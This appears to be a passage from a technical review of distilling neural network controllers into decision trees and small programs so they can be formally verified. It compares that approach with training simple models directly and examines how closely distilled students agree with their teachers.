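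Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample by hand and found two repairs. In the first, they identified a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. In the second, they kept the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. For each repair, Z3 proved that the controller never loses, again in just under five seconds.

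According to a footnote in their paper, the network did not lose from the start that defeated the tree, but the researchers could not tell whether it would lose from others. Copying therefore introduced a fault in this case. Anyone who had replaced the network with the tree because their scores were equal would have got a controller that fails from a start the original handles.

The swap also helps engineers who require a proof before deployment, because they can repair the copy and check it again. The tree was small enough for a person to find the fault and correct it with one extra test, and for a solver to confirm that the correction caused no new fault elsewhere. Retraining a network to handle one starting state can change its actions in many other states, and the researchers had no comparable way to check the result. They exhaustively searched only the tree, so the experiment shows that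 the repaired tree never loses the toy game but not that it is safer than the network, which may never lose either.

The repairs also changed what the proof covers. The extra test came from the engineers rather than the teacher, so the repaired tree is no longer purely a copy. Lengthening the paddle changes the game, and the original tree still loses with the original paddle.

Bastani and colleagues left automatic repair to future work, and König and colleagues have since built a version of it. Their verifier traces each violation back to the region of states that led to it. Training then resumes with half of its runs starting from such regions, and the verifier checks the new tree. On the pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. In another task, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 attempts produced a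 tree proved to get the car to the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. König and colleagues trained these trees directly, but the method works on any tree whose tests each compare one number with a threshold, including an extracted one. Because their verifier encloses the reachable states in slightly oversized shapes, it may report violations that cannot occur, but it never reports an unsafe tree as safe.

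### Ten steps of pole balancing

The safety proof for the pole shows that the three-node tree meets the specification from the first section when the system starts within 0.05 of zero. Z3 proved this in 1.5 seconds, using the ten-step limit and linear approximation described there.

In the usual cart-pole benchmark, ten steps last a fifth of a second. The benchmark's equations show that a controller that always pushes the same way tips an upright pole past 12 degrees in about nine steps. A ten-step proof with a 12-degree limit would therefore rule out little beyond the crudest failures. König and colleagues' high-scoring trees pass at ten steps but fail at 200, so the longer claim needs its own proof.

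The proof for the pole lacks an equivalent of the invariant in toy Pong, which would be a set of states that the controller never leaves. Bastani and colleagues suggest looking for such a set, and also replacing the linear approximation with upper and lower bounds on the true equations. A proof that holds for everything between the bounds also holds for the true equations, while a proof for the approximation alone isn't guaranteed to.

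### A stable copy needed a different teacher

A controller is *stable* if every run that starts close enough to the upright position settles there. The network and tree in the first section that scored 200 were not stable, so no verifier could have proved that they were.

Bastani and colleagues replaced the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a standard control method that uses the equations of motion to choose actions that keep the system close to a target. The tree they extracted from it also scored 200 and again has three nodes, but each leaf now contains a linear formula for the force.

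To prove stability, the researchers used a *Lyapunov function*, a measure similar to energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every run. If such a function V decreases throughout the region where V(s) ≤ ρ, then every run that starts in the region stays there and ends at the target. They chose a quadratic V and searched for a large ρ with sum-of-squares optimisation, which shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The method requires polynomials, so they replaced the true equations with a degree-5 Taylor approximation.

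The computation took 3.9 seconds. The region it proved stable includes every state in which all four numbers are within 0.03 of zero, so the tilt can be up to 1.7 degrees and the cart up to 3 centimetres from the centre. This box has only 13 per cent of the volume of the box of starting states in the safety proof. But the stable region is far larger than the one the researchers obtained by checking small cells of the state space one at a time. That method had covered 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume after more than ten minutes.

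This result gives only limited support to copying. The proof uses only the leaf that contains the upright position, which applies a single linear formula, and it requires runs to stay in that leaf's part of the state space. The teacher also applied a linear formula close to upright, so an engineer could have tried the same method on the teacher directly. The example better supports choosing a teacher with the specification in mind, because an accurate copy of an unstable controller will usually be unstable too.

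### Robustness in Atari Pong

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the Atari version of Pong, so they could not prove that the tree never loses. Instead, they measured its *robustness*, which is how far the input numbers can shift before the action changes. For each leaf with a different action, a linear program finds the distance to the nearest state in that leaf's box, and the shortest of these distances is the robustness. At five randomly chosen states, the robustness ranged from 0.5 to 2.8.

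In the timings from the first section, this tree took just under 2.9 seconds per state, far less than Reluplex needed for a network. But the advantage depends on the tree's size. Plain DAgger, without VIPER's weighting, needed 7,967 nodes to reach a perfect score, compared with 769 for VIPER. The larger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state, while Reluplex needed only 12 seconds for the network's easiest state.

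Robustness also doesn't guarantee good play, since a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust but loses the game. Five states are also a tiny sample of those that occur in play.

The teacher plays from the pixels on the screen, whereas the tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which another program extracts from the image. This makes specifications easier to write, because a condition such as "the ball is within half a unit of this point" is simple to state in coordinates and very awkward in pixels. However, the proof holds only while the extraction is accurate to within the proved distance. An engineer who deploys the tree also deploys the extraction program, which the researchers did not verify.

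### What the proofs assume

The four proofs differ in their assumptions as much as in their conclusions.

| Proof | What holds | Environment model | Inputs | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | The repaired controller never loses if the ball starts in the upper half | Exact rules of a frictionless game with a minimum ball speed | Exact positions and velocities | Unlimited |
| Pole, safety | The tilt stays within its limit from starts within 0.05 | Linear approximation | Exact positions, angles and velocities | 10 steps |
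| Pole, stability | Runs settle at upright from starts within 0.03 | Degree-5 Taylor approximation | Exact positions, angles and velocities | Unlimited |
| Atari Pong | The action stays the same near each of five states | None | Numbers extracted from the image, with errors up to the proved distance | One step |

A proof about a network would need the same kinds of assumption about the environment, and copying the network does not justify them. If the real cart has friction that the equations leave out, neither the tree's proof nor a network's would apply to it. The engineer needs separate evidence, such as measurements of the real equipment, that the environment model is accurate enough.

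### Newer proofs about trees and programs

Later researchers have applied the approach to larger systems, sometimes with weaker guarantees. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the networks that control a team of simulated drones into decision trees. Five drones move around a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 tests and agrees with its network on 97.9 per cent of held-out examples. They checked the trees with PRISM, a tool that calculates the probabilities of events in a random process. By PRISM's calculation, the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements, and the probability of a collision during a run was 0.3 per cent, below the 1 per cent limit. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost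 four hours for seven.

The PRISM model only approximates the trees, however. It makes each drone depart at random from its tree's choice, about 6 per cent of the time on average, to reflect how mixed the network's actions were within each leaf. It also models the drones in pairs, using statistics from 1,000 simulated runs to represent the behaviour of the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal then add up the collision risks of all the pairs, which is valid because the chance of any collision is at most the sum of the chances for each pair. But each pair's risk is an estimate, and they explicitly do not claim that their bounds are conservative.

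Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair and conclude that the total would still be well below the limit, but their figures do not support this. Five drones form ten pairs, so the allowance is 0.8 points, which would raise the risk from 0.3 to 1.1 per cent. For seven drones, they calculate an allowance of 1.68 points, which exceeds the limit by itself. The 0.3 per cent is therefore an estimate made with a verification tool rather than a proven figure. They also use it as evidence about the original networks, and a later section discusses this different use of a copy.

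Exact results are possible when an environment has few enough states to list. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, trained a network to fetch a key and open a door in a world with 16,944 reachable states. The copy is a program in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules. Garrido-Merchán queried the network in every state and calculated exactly how much reward the program loses where the two disagree. A worst-case bound on the loss was too loose to be informative, but the exact calculation gave a useful figure in all 15 repetitions and was typically about 13,700 times tighter. A further stage edits the program's rules, keeping only edits that an exact calculation shows increase the reward. The edited program achieved the highest possible reward every time.

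The task has so few states that the same calculations work for the network, and Garrido-Merchán also computes the teacher's exact reward. Verification in this task therefore doesn't require a copy, though copying produces a program that people can read and edit.

Listing every state is impossible when the measurements are continuous, and accurate copies can then become very large. Garrido-Merchán considers a teacher whose boundary between two actions runs diagonally through d measurements, each divided into B intervals. Rules that compare one measurement at a time with a threshold must approximate the diagonal with a staircase, which takes on the order of B^(d−1) rules. The copy's disagreement with the teacher shrinks in proportion to 1/B, so for the pole, where d = 4, reducing it tenfold could take a thousand times as many rules. A highly faithful copy may therefore be no easier to verify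 than the network.

A less faithful copy can be much smaller and almost as good. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) studies finite environments with known probabilities, for which standard tools can compute the best policy as a table. In a small maze, the best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree with four levels of tests, while a slightly different policy takes 13.3 steps and needs only two levels. For an environment with 1.5 million states, the researchers reduced a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1 per cent of the performance. They calculated each tree's value on the complete model of the environment rather than from sampled runs, so these figures are exact for that model.

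### Verifying networks directly in 2026

Bastani and colleagues argued for copying networks because the originals are hard to verify, so their argument weakens as network verification improves. The verifier in their comparison, Reluplex, dates from 2017. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tool in the main track of the 2026 competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

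One group of 186 tasks involves 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allow about 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. The first attempts at these tasks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

The competition also included questions about whole runs. Twelve tasks concerned *safety certificates*. A certificate is a network that marks out a set of safe states the controller should never leave, and it plays the same role as the invariant in toy Pong. The tools had to check it over an entire bounded state space, with the controller and the equations of motion built into the network being checked. Three tools settled all twelve tasks, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. In another 80 tasks, the tools had to determine whether a network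 controller for a simulated quadrotor drone satisfies the conditions for stability, and two tools settled all of them. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to prove the stability of a network controller except by enumerating cells of the state space.

These closed-loop networks are small, with at most a few thousand parameters and six state variables, and in the quadrotor tasks another small network approximates the equations of motion. The designers also trained the certificates and the quadrotor controller with verification in mind, so the results do not show that a tool could verify an arbitrary teacher. But the pole's teacher in the safety experiment was a network with only one hidden layer and four inputs, so an engineer with the same problem in 2026 would have good reason to try to verify the teacher before copying it.

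Results for larger networks are more uneven. The best tool proved all 18 properties of the largest one, an image classifier, but these again cover only small changes to particular images. On a set of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the overall winner proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool reported proofs of all 200, but the test would rarely expose a false proof because its designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples. The winner settled 38 of 60 tasks in another set, whose designer chose them partly for their difficulty. Marzari and colleagues describe single-step verification as the most mature part of the field, while proofs about long runs still depend on approximations that become more conservative as runs get longer.

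A network verifier can also be wrong. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they do not yet require proofs that another program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its results at every layer. A tree that only compares measurements with thresholds has no arithmetic to round, which is an advantage even when a verifier can handle the network.

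Direct verification has made much less progress with language models. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the units of text it processes, has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one, so practical proofs need inputs with a compact formal description, such as a grammar. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains guarantees about attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others, in the first two layers of GPT-2. These guarantees cover small neighbourhoods around a few sample inputs. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the version used has 124 million parameters and twelve layers. A guarantee about its output would still have to extend through the other ten layers.

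## Experiments on the performance lost, and on training the simple model directly

A copy has to be small enough to verify, and shrinking it can reduce its performance. Bastani and colleagues' trees matched their teachers' scores in all three games. A further experiment used half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running. There the tree scored 4,014, about 4 per cent below the teacher network's 4,189. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, nearly thirteen times as many as the one for Atari Pong, and the researchers reported no proof about it.

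### Size and score in Pong

Bastani and colleagues measured how the score in Atari Pong depends on the size of the decision tree. They trained trees with depth limits from 4 to 16, first with VIPER and then with plain DAgger, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
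| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Gaining the last point, from a score of 20 to 21, takes six times as many nodes with VIPER, so an engineer who can give up that point gets a tree that is much easier to verify. DAgger's trees were between 4 and 27 times as large as VIPER's at the same score. Bastani and colleagues think this is because VIPER prioritizes critical states.

A later experiment did not show this advantage. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, present INTERPRETER, which extracts a small tree from a network and rewrites it as a Python program. They tested it with and without the weighting on the original Atari Pong, and trees of the same size scored about the same on average. The weighting also made little difference to the training loss on a set of classic control tasks.

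They suggest three possible explanations. The first is that weighting may help only when the teacher's values are accurate. Bastani and colleagues' Pong teacher was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of every action, while Kohler and colleagues' teacher supplied only action probabilities. The second is that INTERPRETER's trees can compare two inputs in one test. The third is that Kohler and colleagues limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. Under a depth limit, CART keeps splitting each branch until the branch reaches the limit or its examples all have the same label, so the node count can include many splits that barely affect the score.

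Weighting can even make a tree larger. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained trees on recordings of the teacher and penalised each action by how much reward the teacher estimated it would lose. They note that fitting the same data this way takes a larger tree than behaviour cloning does, so for small trees they add a fixed penalty for every disagreement with the teacher. This doesn't contradict the Pong results, because a tree can score well without fitting all the data. But the tenfold reduction in tree size at a perfect score comes from one teacher, one set of inputs and one way of limiting size, so engineers should try training both with and without weighting on their own task.

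### What the tree can test

The inputs and the permitted tests can matter more than the number of nodes. With 64 nodes, Kohler and colleagues' programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. These programs can test the difference between two inputs, such as the player's current position minus the previous one. When the researchers allowed only one input per test, no tree came close to the teacher, even with many nodes.

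Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree tested only one input at each node and still played perfectly. A likely reason is that its inputs already included the velocities of the ball and paddle. A velocity is a difference between two positions, so a tree that receives only positions has to approximate it in steps, using many single-input tests. Supplying the right inputs can therefore replace many nodes.

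Two-input tests give the leaves slanted boundaries. Linear programming can handle these, but verifiers that need every leaf to be a box cannot. Two-input tests also multiply the number of candidate tests. The 172 inputs in the game Seaquest form 14,706 pairs, and training ran out of memory on the games with the most inputs. Kohler and colleagues solved this by removing inputs that never change, which left 54 inputs and 1,431 pairs for Seaquest.

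More nodes don't always help. In the game Tennis, a single 64-node program performed worse than the teacher. Two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, together performed better than the 64-node program, so CART had evidently not found this division by itself. The programs controlled two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper, poorly.

Garrido-Merchán tested a different kind of input on a task in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door. The copy was a Prolog program of nine rules about relations between objects, such as "move toward the key", which apply on a grid of any size. The program learned from a teacher on an 8 × 8 grid, then averaged 0.947 on 6 × 6 grids and 0.988 on 16 × 16 grids. Decision trees with tests on absolute coordinates, such as x ≤ 4, did as well on the 8 × 8 grid but scored zero on the other sizes. Garrido-Merchán attributes the difference to the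 inputs, so a tree that tests relations might also work on other grid sizes.

Relations help little when the inputs are just a few physical measurements. On the pole task, Garrido-Merchán's rule lists won none of 15 comparisons with trees from CART and VIPER. Having more measurements can also greatly increase the number of rules needed for finer resolution. Making the staircase along a diagonal boundary ten times finer could take a thousand times as many rules for the pole, but ten million times as many for a simulated lunar lander with eight measurements. The lander's copies still scored below the teacher at the finest resolution tried.

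### Small trees that beat their teachers

Some copies outperform the original. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) extends VIPER to teams in which every agent has its own tree. Its algorithm, HydraVIPER, limits each tree to a depth of 4, so it has at most 15 tests. The comparison below includes trees trained only on recordings of the teacher.

| Task | Measure | Teacher | HydraVIPER | Recordings only |
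|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three targets | Penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 144.5 | 221.2 |
| Two agents guard targets from an adversary | Reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Three traffic junctions in Cologne | Queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 16.7 | 137.7 |
| Seven traffic junctions in Ingolstadt | Queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 19.8 | 169.4 |

The trees did clearly worse than the teacher on the first task, with a penalty 18 per cent higher. Letting the trees grow to a depth of 5 did not help in a test with a small training budget, possibly because there was too little data to coordinate the larger trees. In Ingolstadt, the trees shortened the queues by 14 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. The intervals do overlap for Cologne and for the guarding task, so those differences may be due to chance.

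In realistic traffic simulations, decision trees trained only on recordings produced queues more than seven times as long as the teacher's. The theorems on behaviour cloning allow losses of this kind.

HydraVIPER's final step may help explain how its trees could beat the teacher. After 100 rounds of training, it keeps the candidate trees that perform best, even if others agree more closely with the teacher. To that extent, Chen and colleagues were already optimising the trees directly.

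### The case for skipping the teacher

When a three-node tree balances the pole as well as a network does, the task evidently did not need a network, and the engineer could have looked for the tree from the start.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for training a simple model directly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). For many problems, many different models fit the data almost equally well, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin concludes that people often give up simplicity without gaining accuracy, and that they should search for an accurate simple model before settling for a complex one.

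Rudin mainly criticized using a complex model to make decisions and a simpler one to explain them. Deploying the copy avoids that problem, because the simple model makes the decisions itself. But given the argument about near-equal models, it is still unclear why anyone should train the complex model first.

Control tasks probably have many near-equal policies, because a policy's score depends only on the states it reaches, and in many of those states several actions may do equally well. Andriushchenko and colleagues give an extreme example with about a million states. A standard solver found an optimal policy, but copying it exactly took a tree with 393,000 tests, because the tree had to reproduce hundreds of thousands of choices that made no difference to the result. Their own search found an equally good policy with no tests. It always tries the same action and picks at random among the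 others when that action is unavailable.

Copying also optimizes the wrong objective when the tree is too small to match its teacher, because training rewards the tree for resembling a policy it cannot carry out. A direct search can instead evaluate each tree by the score it achieves.

A large set of models that perform almost equally well makes a simple one likely but doesn't guarantee it. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that some of their tasks, including a 12 × 12 grid of ice and holes, need decision trees more than eight levels deep for a good score. Finding a simple model can also be hard even when one exists. Rudin called optimising models such as decision trees the foremost grand challenge for the field, as Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPOT*.

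### Direct search compared with copying

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, compared the two approaches on 13 tasks with finite lists of states. Their method, OMDT, expresses the search for the best tree as a single optimisation problem. Let x(s, a) be how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for slightly less. The method maximises the total reward

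Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) · r(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. For every state s, the frequencies must satisfy

Σ_a x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a} P(s | s′, a) · x(s′, a).

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a) is the probability of moving there from s′ after action a, and γ is the discount, 0.99 in the experiments. The equation requires the policy to leave each state as often as it enters it, apart from the discount. Further variables represent the test at each node and the action at each leaf, and x(s, a) must be zero unless the tree takes action a in state s. A solver then searches for the best tree of a given depth and calculates an upper limit on the performance of any such tree. If the tree it finds reaches that limit, the tree is provably optimal for its depth.

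Vos and Verwer gave VIPER an optimal teacher with exact values, so its losses cannot be due to a weak teacher. Both methods produced trees with at most seven tests. The scores below are scaled so that choosing actions at random gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 1.

| Task | States | Copying | Direct search, 5 minutes | Direct search, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
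| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Computer network, first version | 256 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Computer network, second version | 256 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Computer network, tree version | 128 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 |
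| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the other three tasks, copying and the two-hour direct search both scored 1.00. Overall, the two-hour search scored higher than copying on eight tasks, the same on three and lower on two, one of them by only 0.01. When limited to five minutes, direct search scored lower than copying on seven of the 13 tasks, although copying took more than half an hour on eight tasks.

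A small tree trained to copy a teacher can waste leaves on places it never reaches. In the frozen lake task, an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into holes. On the 12 × 12 lake, the optimal teacher often passes through the right-hand side. The small tree cannot follow that route and never gets there, but VIPER still used some of the tree's few leaves to imitate the teacher there. That left too few to avoid the holes on the left, where the tree does go. Vos and Verwer argue that more training time would not solve this.

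The XOR result has a different cause. In that task, the right action depends on a combination of two inputs, and neither is very informative alone. CART picks tests greedily, so it gives little weight to splitting on either one. Direct search scored 1.00 with a tree of the same size, so the tree was large enough for the task. A better algorithm for fitting trees might remove most of this loss while still using the teacher.

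### Larger tasks and training by gradient

OMDT requires the probability of every transition between states, and the solver's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Newer methods partly reduce the running-time problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues' search did about as well as OMDT on 10 smaller tasks. On 11 larger ones, OMDT never found a better tree than the search did at any depth from one to eight.

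SPOT alternates between calculating the value of every state under the current tree and searching for the tree that would do best if those values applied after the next action. Xiong and colleagues compared it with OMDT on nine tasks with up to 7,958 states, allowing an hour for each. From a random start, SPOT won five and lost four. When it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it won five, tied one and lost three. The three losses contradict Xiong and colleagues' description of this second version as consistently better.

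Some of the reported percentage gains are also small in absolute terms. An improvement of 506 per cent on one task is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. The gain on a model of the FireWire communication protocol is substantial, from 0.05 to 0.64. Xiong and colleagues did not compare SPOT with copying, so their experiments don't show whether SPOT extends OMDT's advantage over VIPER to larger tasks.

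A tree can also be trained by trial and error, as a network would be. Networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the score. A tree has no gradient to follow because its error changes in jumps. Some methods therefore train a soft tree, which blends its branches, and then convert it into an ordinary tree. Vos and Verwer tested one such method and found that its trees did no better than choosing at random.

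SYMPOL, which Marton and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the conversion. Its tree uses ordinary threshold tests whenever it acts, and only the training step treats them as smooth, so the engineer deploys the same tree that training improves. SYMPOL learns from runs in a simulator, so it doesn't need a list of states and transition probabilities. Directly trained models can also be verified, as König and colleagues showed with controllers for the underpowered car.

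### What a teacher still contributes

Bastani and colleagues used an older method, fitted Q iteration, to train trees directly, and it failed. After 200,000 runs of pole balancing, it averaged only 104.3 points out of 200, while VIPER's trees reached 200. The comparison included the runs needed to train VIPER's teacher. This is evidence against only one older algorithm, and we can infer little about SYMPOL from it.

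Copying a teacher model helps most when the task is too large for an exact search. In tic-tac-toe, copying with VIPER took 21 seconds and scored 0.80, whereas two hours of direct search with OMDT scored 0.43. VIPER can also work from a simulator alone, which OMDT cannot.

OMDT needs an environment model, as a closed-loop proof does, but it usually can't use the same one directly. The model for a proof usually consists of equations over continuous measurements, and OMDT requires a finite list of states. Dividing each of the pole's four measurements into 20 intervals gives 160,000 states. For a tree with seven tests, the optimisation problem would then have about 1.8 million variables, nearly thirty times as many as for tic-tac-toe.

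The teacher can also be a person. Kohler and colleagues copied an expert's rule for fertilising maize into a program with five tests, and the program chose the same amount of fertiliser as the rule every time. This kind of copying needs only the expert's decisions, whereas direct optimisation needs a reward that captures the expert's goal.

Engineers can combine the two approaches by starting a direct search from a copy. Andriushchenko and colleagues began their tenfold reduction of a large tree with an exact copy of an optimal policy. A good starting point can matter a lot. On the FireWire task, SPOT scored 0.64 when it started from OMDT's tree and −0.01 when it started at random.

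An engineer who trains the tree directly may still want a strong network for comparison, because the tree's score alone doesn't show how much performance is lost by using a simple model. On the 12 × 12 frozen lake, the tree found by direct search scored more than three times as high as the copy, but it achieved only about two thirds of the optimal policy's improvement over random choice.

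## Experiments on agreement with the teacher, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Evidence about a teacher applies to its copy only as far as the two models agree, so researchers measure how often they do. Most of these experiments use classifiers, which sort images, sounds or text into categories, because agreement is easy to count when each model gives one answer per input.

### Two measures and a baseline

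*Top-1 agreement* is the share of test inputs on which both models rank the same answer first. Many networks also give a probability for every possible answer, and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares these probabilities. If p(y) is the teacher's probability for answer y and q(y) is the copy's, the divergence for one input is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · ln(p(y) / q(y)).

It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and researchers average it over the test set.

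A copy can do well on top-1 agreement and badly on divergence, or the reverse. Suppose the teacher gives an image a probability of 0.60 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog". A copy that gives 0.49 and 0.51 picks a different answer, yet its divergence is only 0.02. A copy that gives 0.99 and 0.01 picks the same answer, but its divergence is 1.2. The second copy no longer reflects the teacher's uncertainty, which matters if uncertain cases go to a person for review. Top-1 agreement is the natural measure for a decision tree that outputs a single action. Such a tree in effect gives every other action a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite whenever the teacher gives any of them a nonzero probability.

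On any one test set, the accuracies of two models can differ by no more than the rate at which the models disagree. If the teacher is right on 90 per cent of inputs and the copy agrees with it on 95 per cent, the copy's accuracy is between 85 and 95 per cent. Two models can have equal accuracy and still disagree often. If each is right on 60 per cent of inputs, they can disagree on as many as 80 per cent.

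High agreement does not prove copying either, because two accurate models agree wherever both are right. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 per cent. The 75 per cent model must agree with the 95 per cent model on at least 70 per cent of inputs, while the 55 per cent model can agree with the 95 per cent model on at most 60 per cent. As a baseline, they train another student in the same way from a different teacher and measure how often it agrees with the first teacher.

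Each of these figures is an average over one set of inputs. Two models that agree on 99 per cent of a test set may disagree on every input of a kind that is rare in the test set but could make up half of the copy's inputs after deployment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations of a network as simpler substitutes for it, warns that substitutes that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter standard, which requires the copy to equal the teacher on every input in a stated domain. Garrido-Merchán could check this in a world with 16,944 states, but no test set can establish it for photographs.

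### Copies with enough capacity to match

Stanton and colleagues tested whether low agreement results from the copy's small size. They used *self-distillation*, in which the copy has the same architecture as its teacher. Such a copy would agree perfectly if it had the teacher's parameters, so a lack of capacity cannot explain a failure to match.

The method worked as expected on an easy task. The teacher was a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from only 200 examples. With enough additional images labelled by the teacher, the copy agreed with the teacher on more than 99 per cent of test images.

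The researchers then used a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They enlarged the training set with synthetic images. As they added more, the copy agreed with its teacher on more of the test photographs, but agreement stayed below 80 per cent. The copy was more accurate than its teacher when they added few synthetic images, but its accuracy fell and it lost this advantage as it came to resemble the teacher.

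When the teacher was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks, the copy's agreement and accuracy rose together. An ensemble is usually more accurate than any one of its members, so the copy could become more accurate by matching it. But with an ensemble of five, the best training scheme reached only 86 per cent agreement. Copies of other teachers often came close to that figure.

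To find the cause, Stanton and colleagues measured agreement on the training inputs. With 50,000 synthetic images in the training set, the copy matched its teacher on only 95 per cent of the inputs, and with heavily altered photographs it matched on 60 per cent. In a smaller network, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement from 79 to 83 per cent. Starting the copy near the teacher's parameters made a much bigger difference. Agreement reached nearly 100 per cent when the copy's initial parameters were a mixture of 37.5 per cent teacher values and 62.5 per cent random values, but with 25 per cent teacher values, training still settled on a different solution.

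That failure comes from gradient training, which CART does not use. But CART chooses tests greedily, so it can also miss a better tree within its size limit, as it did on the XOR task. A low agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that no copy of the permitted size could do better.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models to test how much of a copy's agreement with its teacher comes from distillation rather than coincidence. One control had the same architecture and initial parameters as the teacher but was trained on the correct labels, without the teacher's answers. On TinyImageNet, another collection of photographs, this control disagreed with the teacher on 15.3 per cent of test images. The copy disagreed on 15.1 per cent, so little of its 85 per cent agreement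 with the teacher can be credited to distillation.

Copying had a larger effect when the teacher had trained on randomly altered photographs and fitted its training data less closely. Disagreement with the teacher was then 13.6 per cent for the copy and 19.6 per cent for the control. However, agreement on the teacher's wrong answers rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than agreement on its right ones, perhaps partly because independent networks already tend to agree where the teacher is right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise there. Whatever the reason, the teacher's mistakes are among the things a copy is most likely to pick up.

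A second control model learned partly from a useless teacher that gave every category the same probability. This control was often the most accurate model, so higher accuracy after distillation does not show that the copy resembles its teacher.

### Agreement and performance

Learning from the teacher helps more when the student has less data than the teacher had. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025), students with a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training photographs reached 35 per cent accuracy learning from the correct labels and 61 per cent learning from the teacher. With all the photographs, learning from the teacher gained only 2 points. Softening the correct labels without a teacher, which is equivalent to using the useless teacher, never gained more than 0.6 points on this task.

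Across datasets of different sizes, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the students whose agreement rose most also gained the most accuracy, although agreement never reached 100 per cent. These results are compatible with the 2021 results, although the paper presents them as a revision of the 2021 conclusions. A teacher trained on ten times as much data, like an ensemble, has learned things that the student could not have learned from its own labels, so matching it helps. If the teacher has no such advantage, matching it mostly gives the student the teacher's mistakes.

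Studies of language models have found a weaker link between agreement with the teacher and student performance. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared their final answers with the teacher's. Agreement reached 94.5 per cent on one set of arithmetic problems. But the correlation between agreement and student performance was negative on all six mathematical tests and statistically significant on two of them, with a low of −0.63. None of the correlations on eight common-sense tests was significant.

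In a parallel comparison with model size, Ramesh and colleagues use "student performance" to mean the gain from distillation. If it also means that in these correlations, a negative value may arise partly because some students were already close to a good teacher and had little left to gain.

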